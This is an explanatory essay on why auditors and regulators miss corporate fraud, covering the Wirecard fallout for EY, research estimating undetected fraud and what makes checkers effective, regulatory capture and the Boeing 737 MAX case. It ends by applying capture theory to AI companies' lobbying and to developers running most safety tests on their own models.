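The German audit watchdog, APAS, finished its investigation in April 2023. It found breaches of duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. According to RTÉ's *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal*, the ban covered all listed companies and most banks and insurers. EY could keep its existing clients. APAS also penalised five individual auditors, whom it did not name.

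The German firm that faces the lawsuits had annual revenue of €714 million, according to a report reposted by this.kiji.is, so it took in the amount of the fine about every six hours. Losing clients probably hurt it more. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that EY lost several large audit clients, including Commerzbank, the fund manager DWS and the state-owned bank KfW, and had won no significant new ones. All three had lost money on Wirecard through loans or shares, which fits the finding that companies lose trust when they harm the people they trade with. Clients that had lost nothing on Wirecard had less reason to leave, and changing auditors is expensive.

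APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, which could change what EY owes by more than a billion euros. In the years in question, German law capped an auditor's liability to a listed company at €4 million per audit for negligence but set no limit for intentional breaches. Ten negligent audits would cost EY at most €40 million, or about 3% of what Wirecard's insolvency administrator is claiming.

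### The civil claims

EY is the main target of the lawsuits because it can pay. Reuters' *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion euros in damages* (2023) reports that Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY for €1.5 billion in a Stuttgart court in December 2023. He argues that EY should never have issued clean opinions. Aussiedlerbote's *Wirecard insolvency administrator demands a lot of money from EY* reports that EY had declined to settle and that Jaffé had to sue before the time limit expired at the end of the year. EY has rejected the claims.

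In a separate case, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on 11 December 2025 that EY must tell Jaffé what its audit files contain and let him inspect them. He can now read EY's notes on what it asked for, what it received and what it disregarded. The law firm SZA expects the ruling to strengthen the position of audited companies in future liability cases.

About 50,000 Wirecard shareholders claimed damages from the insolvent company because they had bought shares on the basis of false information. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that these claims don't rank as ordinary insolvency claims, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Shareholders therefore come after the banks and other creditors, who will recover only part of their money.

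Many shareholders had also hoped to sue EY through a model case, a German procedure in which a court decides common questions for thousands of investors at once. In February 2025, the Bavarian Supreme Court ruled that the model case could not include claims against EY. The procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and the court reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts containing EY's opinion. The lead claimant, a bank clerk who had lost half a million euros, appealed along with 1,076 others. Knauth (2026) reports in *Wirecard-Skandal* that the Federal Court of Justice rejected all the appeals.

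Investors can still sue EY for breaching its auditing duties, and courts had suspended many such suits while the model case was pending. Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026) describes a suit by a bank that had lent to Wirecard, in which the dispute over the suspension reached the Federal Court of Justice in February 2026. Some investors' lawyers welcomed the rejection of the model-case appeals because they want to resume the suspended suits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). DW reports that a group of private and institutional investors is seeking more than €700 million from EY, with British litigation funders paying the costs in return for a share of any winnings.

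Even if the plaintiffs win, they might not be paid. One person quoted in the report on this.kiji.is feared that EY could turn the German entity being sued into "an empty shell with no operative business and no assets". An auditor in that position would be judgment-proof, like an owner who puts a hazardous business into a company with few assets.

### The criminal trial

Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, and the former chief accountant. Prosecutors accuse them of inflating Wirecard's accounts for years with invented revenue and using the false figures to obtain loans, causing €3 billion in damage. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges and testified for the prosecution, while the chief accountant denies taking part.

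Braun says the partner business was real and that Marsalek and others stole its profits without his knowledge. On 14 September 2026 the judges called this speculation. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said extensive investigation had produced no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled its supposed profits. The court also warned that if it convicts the defendants, it could confiscate their gains, almost €39 million in Braun's case. It probably couldn't collect much of that, since most of his fortune was in Wirecard shares.

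The court has scheduled the verdict for 14 January 2027, though Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that it may be postponed again. Prosecutors were due to request sentences on 10 December 2026, by which time Braun had spent almost six and a half years in custody without a verdict. He plans to speak for a whole day in his final statement to the court.

### What the five failures had in common

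In all five cases, the auditor depended on evidence that the company controlled. Enron held back the document about Chewco's collateral, and WorldCom refused access to its ledger. Parmalat and Satyam handled the letters that auditors used to check on them. Wirecard and its trustee supplied the screenshots. Adding more procedures to an audit gives little extra protection if managers can falsify the evidence for all of them.

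Complexity helped hide some of the frauds but not all. Enron had thousands of related entities, and Wirecard's story involved three partners, a trustee and banks in several countries, so an auditor could spend months on the paperwork without asking whether the money existed. Managers could also tell a sceptic that she hadn't understood the business, and she couldn't easily rule that out. WorldCom, however, simply put expenses in the wrong account.

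Enron's and Wirecard's success made it harder to question them. *Fortune* named Enron America's most innovative company six years in a row. Wirecard was a rare German technology champion, and BaFin treated doubts about it as an attack on the market. Starling Insights' *EY faces €1.5bn lawsuit over Wirecard work* reports that politicians and regulators ignored accusations against the company and in some cases stifled them. An auditor who challenges such a company risks looking foolish if the accounts turn out to be accurate.

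The role of fees is harder to judge. Andersen earned $16.8 million from WorldCom in 2001, of which only $4.4 million was for the audit, and its partners discussed Enron's future fees while deciding whether to keep Enron as a client. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But Enron was Duncan's main client, and losing it could have ended his career at the firm. Duncan decided how hard to push Enron, and his interests therefore differed from Andersen's.

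None of these features can predict fraud by itself. Honest companies also pay their auditors, supply most of the audit evidence and sometimes have complicated structures. The five cases were also chosen because they were large failures, and audits that deterred fraud left no scandal to study. Economists' estimates of how much fraud goes undetected are better evidence of how well auditors do overall.

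### The auditors' defence

Auditors reply that audits were never designed to provide what investors expect. In 1896 an English judge, Lord Justice Lopes, described an auditor as a watchdog and not a bloodhound, and held that auditors could rely on trusted company officials unless something aroused their suspicion. Modern standards require more scepticism, and auditors must look for material misstatement whether it comes from error or fraud. But the standards also state that fraud is harder to find than error because people try to hide it, and hardest to find when several people collude. EY described Wirecard as a sophisticated fraud involving people in several countries, and said that even the most thorough audit might not uncover such a scheme.

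The argument is sound for some of the evidence. If a bank employee signs a false certificate, as apparently happened in Manila, a careful auditor might believe it. Auditors also have no power to search offices or question people under oath. Requiring every audit to be as thorough as KPMG's six-month investigation of Wirecard would be very expensive, and most companies have nothing to hide.

Auditors are harder to excuse for the checks they skipped or handed to the client. International auditing standards tell them to keep control of confirmation requests, which takes little more than finding the recipient's address independently. PwC's Indian affiliates and Grant Thornton both gave up that control. At WorldCom, Andersen could have withheld a clean opinion when the company refused to show it the ledger. EY could have asked OCBC about the trustee accounts in any of the years when Wirecard claimed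 to have money there.

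## How much fraud goes undetected, and what makes checkers better

The frauds from Enron to Wirecard all came to light, so they can't show how often auditors and other checkers miss fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much stays hidden by studying what happened to Arthur Andersen's other clients after the firm collapsed.

### What Andersen's collapse revealed

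Researchers can count the frauds that come to light but not the frauds that companies commit. The link between the two is the detection likelihood, the share of frauds committed that come to light:

share of companies committing fraud = share exposed for fraud ÷ detection likelihood

If investigators expose fraud at 3% of companies and the detection likelihood is one-third, 9% of companies committed fraud. The detection likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the frauds that investigators missed.

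Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After Enron, those companies needed new auditors, who didn't want to inherit another scandal. Journalists and short sellers also had special reason to examine Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues assumed that these clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If so, the rate of exposed fraud among them is the true rate, and comparing it with the lower rate at other companies gives the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny finds.

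Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies couldn't have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they began these frauds, so it couldn't have deterred them. The counts for each group in the table follow from the study's reported totals and ratios.

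| Measure of misconduct | Cases among 353 former Andersen clients | Cases among 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Correction of published accounts, other than for clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Investors' class action over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
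| SEC accounting case | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three go undetected. The estimate pools the top two rows because new auditors were best placed to find false accounts. The auditors would have had little chance of discovering price-fixing, for example, which can also lead to a class action if a company hides it from investors.

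In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives a total of about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The same calculation implies that 41% of companies were misstating their accounts in an average year. Dyck and colleagues warn that this is not the rate of serious misconduct, because many of the misstatements may have been inconsequential.

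With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the 38% fall in share price that follows an accounting scandal becomes an expected loss of about 13%.

### How far to trust the estimate

Andersen's clients may have been more prone to misconduct than other companies, in which case the comparison would exaggerate how much misconduct ordinarily goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of this. Andersen's clients corrected their accounts slightly more often (16.4% against 13.7%), but chance could explain the gap. If the gap was real and carried over into the later period, the estimated likelihood of detecting misstated accounts would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

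Other researchers found that clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, manipulated their earnings more than clients of rival firms there. Dyck and colleagues found no such difference when they matched similar companies in Texas, and leaving Texas out hardly changed their estimates. But leaving out communication and transport companies raised the detection likelihood for frauds exposed by auditors from 0.29 to 0.59, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. That measure rests on only seven cases among Andersen's clients. The figure for misstated accounts stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they removed, so it is the more reliable of the two.

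They also repeated the comparison for misconduct exposed between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. Former Andersen clients then had misconduct exposed about as often as other companies. They should still have had more cases if they had been unusually dishonest, and fewer if the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have come anyway.

Scrutiny certainly missed some fraud among Andersen's clients, so assuming that it exposed everything makes hidden fraud look rarer than it was. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80% of it, the true detection likelihood would be about 0.27, and about 13% of companies would have been committing securities fraud, not 10%. Scrutiny of other companies probably rose after Enron too, which narrows the gap between the groups and also makes hidden fraud look rarer. For these reasons Dyck and colleagues call their figure a lower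 bound.

The 10% estimate is a lower bound on alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court decided whether they had meant to deceive anyone. Dyck and colleagues excluded cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, but some of the remaining companies may have been careless, or may have paid just to end a lawsuit. The estimate also applies the detection likelihood for accounting misconduct to class actions. Using the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 would give 7%.

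Other methods mostly give similar or higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs whose answers suggested that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent their performance. All these figures are old, though. The Andersen data end in 2005, when the post-Enron reforms were only starting to take effect, and Dyck and colleagues don't claim to know whether those reforms reduced fraud.

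### What fraud costs shareholders

To calculate the cost of fraud, Dyck and colleagues combined their estimate with earlier research. A detected fraud costs a company about 25% of its stock market value in lost trust, two-thirds of the 38% fall that Karpoff and colleagues found after accounting scandals. For undetected fraud, Dyck and colleagues used a finding that shares in companies with suspicious-looking accounts returned 10.9% a year less than others. Hiding a fraud can also be expensive, as when the Japanese company Olympus lost $300 million on bad acquisitions it made to conceal an older loss.

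Average cost of a fraud: 0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 16% of the company's value

Cost across all companies: 10% × 16% ≈ 1.6% of total share value a year

That came to $254 billion in 2004 and would have been $830 billion in 2021. The calculation probably counts some losses twice. A company loses the 25% once, when the fraud comes out, but the 10% includes the company in every year the fraud continues. The 241 class-action frauds covered 464 company-years, almost two years each. Spreading the 25% over two years reduces the total to about 1.1% of share value a year. Some of the 10.9% may also be investors correcting an inflated price, which isn't a cost of the fraud itself. But the calculation leaves out losses to lenders, employees, suppliers and honest competitors.

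Even the lower total is large compared with the cost of prevention. Companies spent an estimated $19.9 billion a year complying with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The law would roughly cover that cost if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%.

### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find who first exposed it. This was often not the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins.

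Companies revealed about 30% of the frauds themselves, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as the aviation or drug authorities | 13% |
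| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Investors' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job includes finding false accounts, together exposed about one case in six. The share exposed by journalists rose to 24% when cases were weighted by the size of fines and settlements. These figures exclude the frauds that auditors deterred.

Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to go looking for it. But of the employees who spoke up and were publicly named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their former role. Auditors also had little to gain from exposing fraud. Half of those who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else. Journalists were the exception, since a big story tended to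 help their careers.

### Paying whistleblowers

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Health companies bill the government heavily, so their employees are much more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received an average of $46.7 million.

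Health care employees might also be more sensitive to wrongdoing because lives are at stake, or see more of what executives do because their companies have fewer layers of management. However, Dyck and colleagues found no similar effect in other regulated industries, and the gap remained after they allowed for layers of management. Rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims, since weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. The percentages imply fewer than ten employee whistleblowers in health care, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

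Protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them did less. Sarbanes–Oxley made it illegal to fire employees for reporting fraud, but the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. A protected job does little for a whistleblower if the company goes bankrupt or nobody will promote them. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. Auditors had just seen Andersen destroyed, and the new law stopped them from selling most consulting services to companies they audited and moved the power to hire and fire them from managers to independent directors. Because these changes happened at almost the same time, we can't tell from the data which one made auditors more willing to speak.

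### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence that checkers respond to their incentives. Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. As in financial auditing, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories in the study paid about $480 for a year's audit, but proper sampling and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

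Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for 233 factories chosen at random, while 240 others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
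3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks came unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks most closely earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of the factories as over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but engineers' back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

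The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, and unusually many readings still fell just under the limit.

Factories also polluted less once the regulator could expect accurate reports. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. The fall is about half as large if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of factories that met the legal limits barely changed. Accurate reports had little effect on the other factories because they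 expected no serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped. The changes probably depended on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them, and back-checks would help less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with auditors too.

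Financial audits would be harder to reform this way. A second team can sample the same chimney in a day but might need months to understand a company like Enron, and assigning a new auditor every year would waste what the last one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such work. Back-checks could still work for simple facts, such as whether Wirecard's trustee accounts held any money.

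### Inspecting the auditors

The United States inspects audit firms rather than repeating their audits. Sarbanes–Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which reviews a selection of each firm's audits and publishes a report. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that the new oversight regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after the regime began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is evidence about investors' beliefs and only indirect evidence about audit quality. In a summary with the same title, Leuz (2015) disclosed that he was an economic adviser to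 the PCAOB and that Gipper was a research fellow there.

Foreign companies listed in the United States provide more direct evidence, because some governments bar PCAOB inspectors from their countries. According to *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, auditors the PCAOB can inspect provide better audits than those it can't. Countries that refuse access may also have weaker auditing for other reasons, so inspections may not account for the whole difference.

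Recent inspection results suggest that audits by the four largest firms have improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that inspectors found the firms had signed off on accounts without enough evidence in 26% of inspected audits in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

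The post's author doubts that audits improved so quickly, since the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but none for this one. A firm can also ask the board to change a draft report before publication, and the law keeps both the draft and the request secret. The author admits that any explanation is speculative, because outsiders can't tell whether auditors became more careful or inspectors more lenient.

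## How regulated companies influence their regulators

If American inspectors have become more lenient towards audit firms, budget cuts or a change of government could explain it just as well as pressure from the firms could. Critics often blame such leniency on regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler wrote the most influential account of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

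### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which officials justified as a defence measure. He estimated that the limit cost the public at least $5 billion a year, and thought the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

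The United States had about 200 million people, so the limit cost each person about $25 a year. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and those who did could vote only for representatives who also decided hundreds of other questions. If 50 oil companies had shared the $2.5 billion equally, each would have gained $50 million a year, enough to justify hiring a team of lobbyists. A legislator who opposed the limit could expect to get little thanks from consumers and to face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

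Stigler also explained why the oil industry sought import quotas instead of cash. Cash would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share, whereas quotas protected the existing ones. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who could enter it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938.

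Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Limits were stricter where rail journeys were shorter, and looser where farmers owned more trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. In a second test, he expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

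### Four routes of influence

**Lobbying** includes meetings with officials, campaign donations, comments on draft rules, and threats to sue or to complain to the politicians who set an agency's budget. It can shape a law before any regulator applies it, as when DuPont helped write the chemicals law that later left PFOA untested.

**The revolving door** is the movement of staff between an industry and its regulator. An official who hopes for a job with a company may go easy on it, or she may be tough on it to impress future employers. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied SEC lawyers who brought cases over false accounts, and found that those who later joined firms defending such cases had generally been tougher than their peers. A ban on changing sides might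 therefore remove some favouritism and also some of the best enforcers. It could also make it harder for regulators to recruit people who understand the industry.

**Regulators' dependence on the industry's information** also helped DuPont avoid limits on PFOA. Honest officials can still make bad decisions if the company chooses what information they see.

Regulators can come to **share an industry's outlook** without favours or deception. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Officials who talk mostly to people in the industry may adopt their assumptions about which risks are serious. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to take the railroads' view more and more as it got older.

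### What the regulator knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has checked designs on the FAA's behalf. For the 737 MAX, the delegated work included the safety assessment of new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

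The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could tip its nose up in some conditions. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

A separate FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted pilots to need only a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed simulator training. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot learned from a simulator session that MCAS could now act at low speeds, but the group did not learn of the change. According to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021), prosecutors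 alleged that Boeing failed to give the group essential details of how MCAS worked and left those details out of aircraft manuals and training materials.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Fortune (2024) reports that the pilots did not know the software existed. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. Those pilots knew about MCAS but could not regain control. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

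Boeing's silence only partly explains why the MAX kept flying after its first crash. The FAA's own analysts estimated after that crash that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for Boeing to correct the software.

### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) reports that the settlement included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' relatives, and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine was less than a tenth of the total and equaled about 21 hours of Boeing's 2018 revenue.

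Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. PubKGroup, a trade publisher, reports that they attributed the concealment to specific individuals and did not consider misconduct pervasive at Boeing. They charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement expired, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

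In May 2025 the department, now under a new administration, offered a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and does not require an independent monitor. O'Connor disagreed that dismissing the charge served the public interest, but he dismissed it on 6 November 2025 because he thought he lacked the power to refuse.

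The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights as crime victims. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

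Civil suits against Boeing continue. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury made the award in August to relatives of a United Nations employee who died in the 2019 crash. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems sue as a group.

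The criminal charge is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Boeing would have had little reason to deceive a regulator that already served its interests, and full disclosure might well have led the evaluation group to require more training. Delegation still made the deception easier, because fewer of the FAA's own staff understood MCAS. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them.

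### The case against treating capture as the rule

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. For example, writers have cited Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but it records only what one railroad lawyer expected to happen.

Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only if it met three conditions:

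1. It sets out what the public interest required, in a form that critics can dispute.
2. It shows that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. It shows that the industry intended this and took action that plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Stigler's method meets at most part of this standard. He inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Large textile firms stopped opposing limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and one economist concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. The firms might equally have stopped because the dispute was over.

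Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the closest American case of regulatory capture, but that it is still hard to prove the airlines' actions caused the board's policies. Congress began deregulating the airlines in 1978 and closed the board in 1985, so even a regulator widely seen as captured could be abolished.

Capture comes in degrees. Suppose a pollution rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year at a cost of $3 billion. Lobbyists then weaken it so that it prevents $5 billion at a cost of $2.5 billion. The public's net gain falls from $7 billion to $2.5 billion, but abolishing the rule would reduce it to zero. Carpenter and Moss call this "weak capture" and use "strong capture" for cases where the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. They suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture.

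Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as the cure for capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that there is also corrosive capture, in which industries use their influence to get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. In those cases the industry may have wanted deregulation from the start.

Corporate crime laws raise another difficulty for Stigler. In *Corporate Crime Legislation* (2004), Vikramaditya Khanna asks why Congress has passed so many of them when companies are among the country's most effective lobbyists. He cites a practitioner's estimate that prosecutors could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through criminal law. He argues that Congress usually passes these laws when it has to respond to a run of scandals during an economic downturn, and that companies tolerate them because the alternatives, such as wider civil liability or criminal liability for managers,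 would hurt them more.

If this explanation is right, the laws reflect corporate influence rather than its failure. But if blocking a law and allowing one both count as influence, the theory is hard to disprove without evidence of what companies lobbied for. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act fits the theory poorly because it exposed chief executives to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, and Khanna expects corporate interests to prevent that kind of personal liability.

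### AI companies and the people who write their rules

Researchers have started applying these ideas to AI companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting, such as warning that regulation would help China win an AI race, as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, the funding of academic research in 10, and the control of information in 9. Most of the experts worried that rules would be too weak or never arrive, and only three discussed Stigler's concern that large companies would use regulation to keep out rivals.

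In early 2024, most respondents in a small sample did not think the companies had already captured US policy, even though they were concerned about the industry's influence.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around four events, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The count shows which tactics reporters wrote about, but not whether a tactic changed a rule, so it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's third condition. The study also counts evasion of the law as capture, although a company can break a privacy law without influencing the people who enforce it.

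Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of influence in 2,664 comments on AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies. University comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and civil society comments contained 2.3 times as many. Companies would be expected to cite more than these groups if they were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, though companies can also supply unpublished data or make their case in private.

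The AI industry's spending on politics has grown. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. In August 2025 backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore not a single interest group, which makes Stigler's theory harder to apply. Rival companies may check each other, or they may each seek rules that suit their own business.

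People also move between AI companies and government. Wei and colleagues describe Cédric O, a former French official who became involved with the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

Some writers treat the risk of capture as a reason not to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it as one argument against a central AI regulator. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong, warns that companies can cite this risk because they don't want any rules. The question is whether a regulator with some industry influence would still do more good than no regulator, and Carpenter and Moss's distinction helps answer it.

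### Who tests the models

Regulators' dependence on the industry for information may be the most serious problem for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Developers run most of the safety tests on their models and largely decide what to publish. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

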